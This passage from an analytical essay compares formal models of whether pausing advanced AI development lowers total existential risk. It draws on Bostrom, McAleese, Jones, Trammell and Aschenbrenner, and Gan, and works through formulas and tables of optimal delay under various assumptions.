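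Even a weak loop could make restrictions last decades longer. If restrictions lost 30 per cent of their strictness each decade when nothing renewed them, they would be half as strict after about 19 years. If the loop offset 20 of those 30 percentage points, this would take about 66 years. The stagnation would outlast most of the people who voted for the rules, but it would not be permanent.

The hardest number to estimate is p, which could be negative. Harm may lead to more restriction, since suspicions about the origin of Covid preceded the new American halt to risky virus research. But Americans became keener on nuclear power when they needed more electricity. Harm from unsolved problems might likewise make people demand AI, in which case p would be negative and the loop would weaken the ban.

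It might also have no effect if people didn't connect the harm with the restriction, and that connection is hard to see in deaths like those from coal pollution in Germany. With p near zero there is no loop, and a restriction lasts only as long as its supporters outnumber or outlast its opponents. Researchers could start to measure p by asking people, before and after a disaster that better AI might have prevented, whether they want more AI or less.

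A serious version would need at least two countries, because a rival's progress could raise m sharply. It would also need delays, since American nuclear capacity kept growing for more than a decade after orders stopped. And k should start low and rise over time, because people would still have the AI models that existed when the ban began and would only gradually run out of problems those models could solve.

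## Whether delay raises or lowers total risk

Delaying advanced AI can reduce transition risk, the one-off danger of catastrophe when the technology is introduced, because researchers get more time to make the launch safe. But background risk adds up during the delay, since a war or an engineered pandemic could ruin civilisation in any year.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters carry a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk from them. If they were the only other danger, delay would clearly lower total risk.

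The dangers that people create are much larger, though nobody knows how much. Another year of waiting lowers the total risk as long as

yearly fall in transition risk > yearly background risk × chance that a launch would succeed

The last factor is needed because a disaster during the wait makes no difference if the launch would have ended in catastrophe anyway. With McAleese's figures and the illustrative background risk used earlier, one in a thousand per year, a year's delay would still lower total risk. It would remove one percentage point of risk and add about a twentieth of a point.

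This comparison assumes that a successful launch more or less ends background risk, because a friendly superintelligence could protect people from everything else. It also leaves out the order in which technologies are invented. If AI comes late, people may have to face advanced synthetic biology or nanotechnology without its help.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

The best-known argument for accepting very long delays is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which starts by estimating the loss from delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

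Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who gives possible people the same weight as existing ones should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small fraction of what is possible. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point is worth at least as much as avoiding that delay.

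Barnett finds two more premises in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, besides the two discussed earlier that he rejects, about replaceable people and the value of a second galaxy. One is that a delay doesn't change how good the later civilisation will be. The other is that a benefit counts the same however far in the future it comes.

He thinks the argument is weak when it needs all four. His best objection is to the claim that the later civilisation would be just as good. People who worry about AI often say that human values are fragile. If so, a million years of cultural and biological evolution could destroy those values as surely as a badly trained AI could. This is a strong argument against waiting a million years but a weak one against waiting thirty.

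The result depends most on how much less people value the future when it is delayed. If they value it 1 per cent less for each year of delay, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of only a year or two.

Bostrom's argument also holds only if the delay ends. He counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe too, so a pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raised the risk of permanent stagnation by the same amount would leave total existential risk unchanged.

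Bostrom also gave a different answer for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today could live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about forty years of life from each person. That would be a terrible loss, but comparable with the losses from poverty or disease. If new medicine could keep some people alive today for long enough, it would have to arrive before they died, so speed would matter as well as safety. He returned to this case 23 years later.

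### The best delay for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching now has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it still gives people more expected years when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

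He then lets people wait. Yearly mortality is m0 before the launch, or 1/40, and m1 after a successful one, or 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r. (If it falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) If the launch comes after t years, the expected number of years left is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−r t)) ÷ m1

The first part is how long people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

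Waiting stops being worthwhile when another moment's delay adds nothing to E(t). Setting the derivative to zero and cancelling the common factors gives

p0 e^(−r t) = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

The left side is the risk that remains at launch, so the right side gives the risk at which people should stop waiting. Solving for t gives the best delay:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p0 (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

If the result is negative, an immediate launch is best. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives:

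| Yearly fall in risk | r | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69% | None |
| 10% | 0.105 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

These delays match Bostrom's published figures. One other entry in his table looks like a misprint. For an initial risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, he prints 14.3 years, the same as for 80 per cent, but the formula gives 31.4 years.

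In the model, delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow. If progress cuts the remaining risk by 1 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers a 50 per cent risk by half a percentage point. But about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 1.25 per cent of people die because of the wait. At 10 per cent a year, the same wait lowers the risk by five points and causes no more deaths. At 50 per cent a year, the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting gains little.

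The model probably overstates the harm of waiting at first. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population per year, a third of the constant 2.5 per cent in his model. The constant rate gives the right average for remaining years of life but puts too many of the deaths early. At the real rate, a year's wait loses about 0.4 points, slightly less than the half-point it gains even when progress is slow. A short delay could therefore be worthwhile where the formula gives none, although the harm of waiting would grow as today's population aged.

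### How much the assumptions change the delay

Bostrom also tries several other assumptions. The table gives the best delay for an initial risk of 50 per cent. The last two rows are illustrations calculated with the same method, not Bostrom's results.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
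| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less in a long life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |
| Basic model, but life expectancy after launch is only 60 years | 74 years | 20 years | 5.4 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with background risk of 0.1% a year | 170 years | 38 years | 8.4 years |

If safety research progresses quickly, the assumptions hardly matter, because every version gives a delay of between three and nine years. But if progress is slow, two people who agree about the danger of AI and the speed of safety research could recommend dates 170 years apart, because one cares about people now alive and the other about whether humanity survives.

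The 74-year figure shows how much the result depends on ageing. Most people now alive would be dead by then, but the formula still gives a long wait because an AI that adds only 20 years to their lives isn't worth a large risk of losing the 40 they already expect.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists. In one example, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years if the risk is 20 or 50 per cent when the pause begins, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

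If better medicine cut people's mortality to that of a 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause in the 50 per cent case would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. A halt to advanced AI would therefore harm living people less if narrower AI tools could still help to cure them.

In other economic models, living people have more reason to refuse AI altogether. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a representative individual would spend heavily to reduce the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer that nobody ever developed transformative AI.

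### When faster growth makes people safer

Bostrom treats background risk as something AI might remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how technological growth in general affects risk and criticise earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe.

The December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* gives two reasons why growth might make people safer. The first is that a society that develops faster spends less time at each level of technology. At an illustrative yearly risk of one in a thousand, crossing a dangerous stage in 100 years instead of 200 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 18 per cent to less than 10.

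The second reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the result an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk rises and then falls as a society gets richer, like pollution in the older Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. They expect acceleration to raise total risk only if policy fails badly or the acceleration itself adds enough danger. In the December 2025 version of their paper, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

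Transition risk complicates the result. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the two economists on dangerous experiments, which a society could avoid by stagnating for ever. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, faster growth brings the danger forward without changing the total. But if running experiments faster makes each one more dangerous, faster growth adds transition risk. The safest growth rate is then finite, but still above zero as long as the present level of technology carries any risk.

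The wealth argument depends on governments spending their money on safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one commenter objects that even rich countries may pay for wars and dangerous technology because they fear defeat. The objection fits AI well, since the United States and China are rich and still afraid of falling behind.

The model is also about speeding up technology as a whole. A pause in AI that didn't affect vaccine research or clean energy might hardly slow a society's progress in reducing other dangers, while still giving alignment researchers time. So Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is a good argument against long stagnation but a much weaker one against a pause limited to AI.

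### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. In one of his models, society chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The total risk therefore grows the longer people use the AI, whereas in Bostrom's model it comes all at once.

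Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and consumption stays flat once people switch it off. They should switch it off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10 per cent gain then only just offsets the 1 per cent risk. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, and that this ratio rises as people get richer.

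The result depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of consumption, people should use the AI for 40 years. This would make them 55 times richer if they survived, but carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, at another rate economists often use, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a total risk of about 4 per cent.

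Stopping means permanent stagnation here, and it can be the right choice because life after the stop is assumed to be comfortable and safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject that assumption. If some yearly risk remained after the stop, people would lose part of the safety they gave up growth to get.

Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model would accept far more risk if AI also reduced mortality. Another car adds little to a rich person's life, but another healthy decade may still be worth a great deal. Nearly all the benefit in Bostrom's own basic model comes from longer lives, which helps explain why his results support accepting so much risk.

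The forum post *modifying jones ai dilemma model* notes that a single utilitarian planner makes the decision in its version of the model, so nobody can defect. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper by adding the option to pause. In August 2025, an update corrected an error in the code behind the table of best pauses, and the new results include cases where some pause is better than none.

### A pause that helps even if safety research fails

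Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, argues that a year's pause might lower the risk even if alignment researchers learned nothing from it. Gan models the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that outperforms the best human experts. He assumes that at full speed this period would last 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, taking both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

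Running the current model adds danger for as long as it continues, and a stronger model adds it faster. Each gain in capability adds further danger. The sum of these over the whole period is the cumulative hazard H. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Suppose the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start. This adds only 0.028 to the hazard, because the first model is relatively safe. Meanwhile, available computing power doubles every six months, so the laboratory restarts with four times as much. It then moves faster through the later stages, where the models are most dangerous to run, which reduces the hazard by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 per cent. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk instead, because by then the model that people keep running is too dangerous.

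Barnett worries that an overhang of unused computing power would make ending a pause dangerous. In Gan's example, the same overhang is why the pause helps, because the example assumes that a gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. This is doubtful, since people in a hurry have less time to notice problems. Gan accepts that faster progress after the pause could add risk if the danger rose more than in proportion to the speed.

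Slowing down can also have the opposite effect to pausing. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of the laboratory's computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every dangerous level of capability.

If safety research is effective, the best time to pause depends on how it works. In Gan's main case, a one-year pause that moves the research computers to safety work is best taken at the start, when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. Bostrom prefers to pause later, when the finished system can be studied. Gan's best starting time also moves later, to month 9, about halfway through, if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost. Pausing then is only three percentage points better than pausing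 immediately.

The 60 points depend on how useful Gan assumes safety research to be. He chose a value for that usefulness, rather than measuring it, so that a year's pause would match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that good regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. He also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and that the danger ends when AI passes the best experts.

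### If the pause might never end

In Bostrom's and Gan's timing models, a pause ends when it is supposed to. The calculation in this subsection illustrates what happens when it might not, and doesn't come from any of these papers.

Suppose that launching without a pause has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and launching after one has a 10 per cent chance. Give a successful launch a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. Going ahead without a pause is then worth 0.8. If q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, and v is the value of permanent stagnation, pausing is worth

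(1 − q) × 0.9 + q × v

If stagnation is worth nothing, pausing is better as long as q is below 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 per cent. If stagnation keeps half the value of success, the limit rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25 per cent. In general, q has to be below

(risk without the pause − risk after it) ÷ (1 − risk after it − v)

| Risk without a pause | Risk after a pause | Highest acceptable q if stagnation is worth nothing | If it is worth half of success |
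|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 19% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% | No limit |

A pause that barely improves safety is a bad bet even if it is very unlikely to become permanent. But if AI is as dangerous as McAleese guessed and a pause would remove most of that danger, pausing could be acceptable even with a large chance of it becoming permanent. In the bottom right case, stagnation is as good on average as developing AI without a pause.

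The value v should include what happens during the stagnation. If a plateau left society at a dangerous level of technology, it would probably end in catastrophe sooner or later. Someone who values the very long future should then set v close to zero, even if the plateau were comfortable enough to seem worth half of success.

The value of q should be how much a particular pause adds to the chance that nobody ever builds advanced AI. Barnett's estimate of 10 to 50 per cent is too broad for this, because it is the chance of any open-ended delay of more than ten years, and most such delays would presumably end. For a company that pauses until a competitor catches up, q could be close to zero, so even a small safety gain would justify the pause. A tightly enforced worldwide ban might lower the risk much more, but it also has the highest q, so it needs a larger safety gain to be worthwhile.

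The length of the pause matters too. If the background risk is one in a thousand per year, a pause that is certain to end could last 118 years before the added danger cancelled the fall in AI risk from 20 to 10 per cent. For people now alive, at Bostrom's mortality rates, deaths during the wait would cancel the gain after only about five years.

People who care mainly about the living should worry that an AI pause will last ten years, but those who give future generations equal weight can accept a pause of that length quite easily. For the second group, the most serious objection is probably the chance that the pause never ends.

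### Inputs nobody has measured

Estimates of the transition risk vary widely. McAleese cites two surveys in which experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 18 and 5 per cent. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 per cent this century, which already accounts for efforts to prevent it. Gan uses 75 per cent but cites a forecasting group that gave 25 per cent for an AI takeover by 2100. These figures cover different events and periods, so averaging them wouldn't help much.

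The speed of safety progress is just as uncertain and has had less attention. McAleese's figure, a fall in risk of one percentage point a year, is his own guess, based on the idea that alignment might take about 50 years to solve. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that is a relative fall of 2 per cent in the first year. At that rate, Bostrom's formula favours launching immediately, while McAleese's comparison with natural risks favours waiting. They differ because Bostrom counts deaths from old age and McAleese counts only threats to civilisation.

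Gan thinks regulators most need evidence about how much safety research reduces danger and how well its results carry over to stronger models. Researchers could start by testing old safety methods on each new model and recording how often they still work. These tests would measure progress on known failures, but perhaps not progress on handling models that hide their intentions.

Background risk and the chance of permanence are harder to measure, since no technological civilisation has yet ended and no pause has lasted long enough to count as permanent. The ethical inputs are value judgements, which more data would not settle. People have to decide how much future generations count, whether a benefit matters less because it comes later, how much a thousandth year of life would be worth, and how much a safe and comfortable world without superintelligence would be worth. If that world is worth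 more than 0.8 times as much as success, the pause in the main example would be worthwhile even if it were certain never to end.
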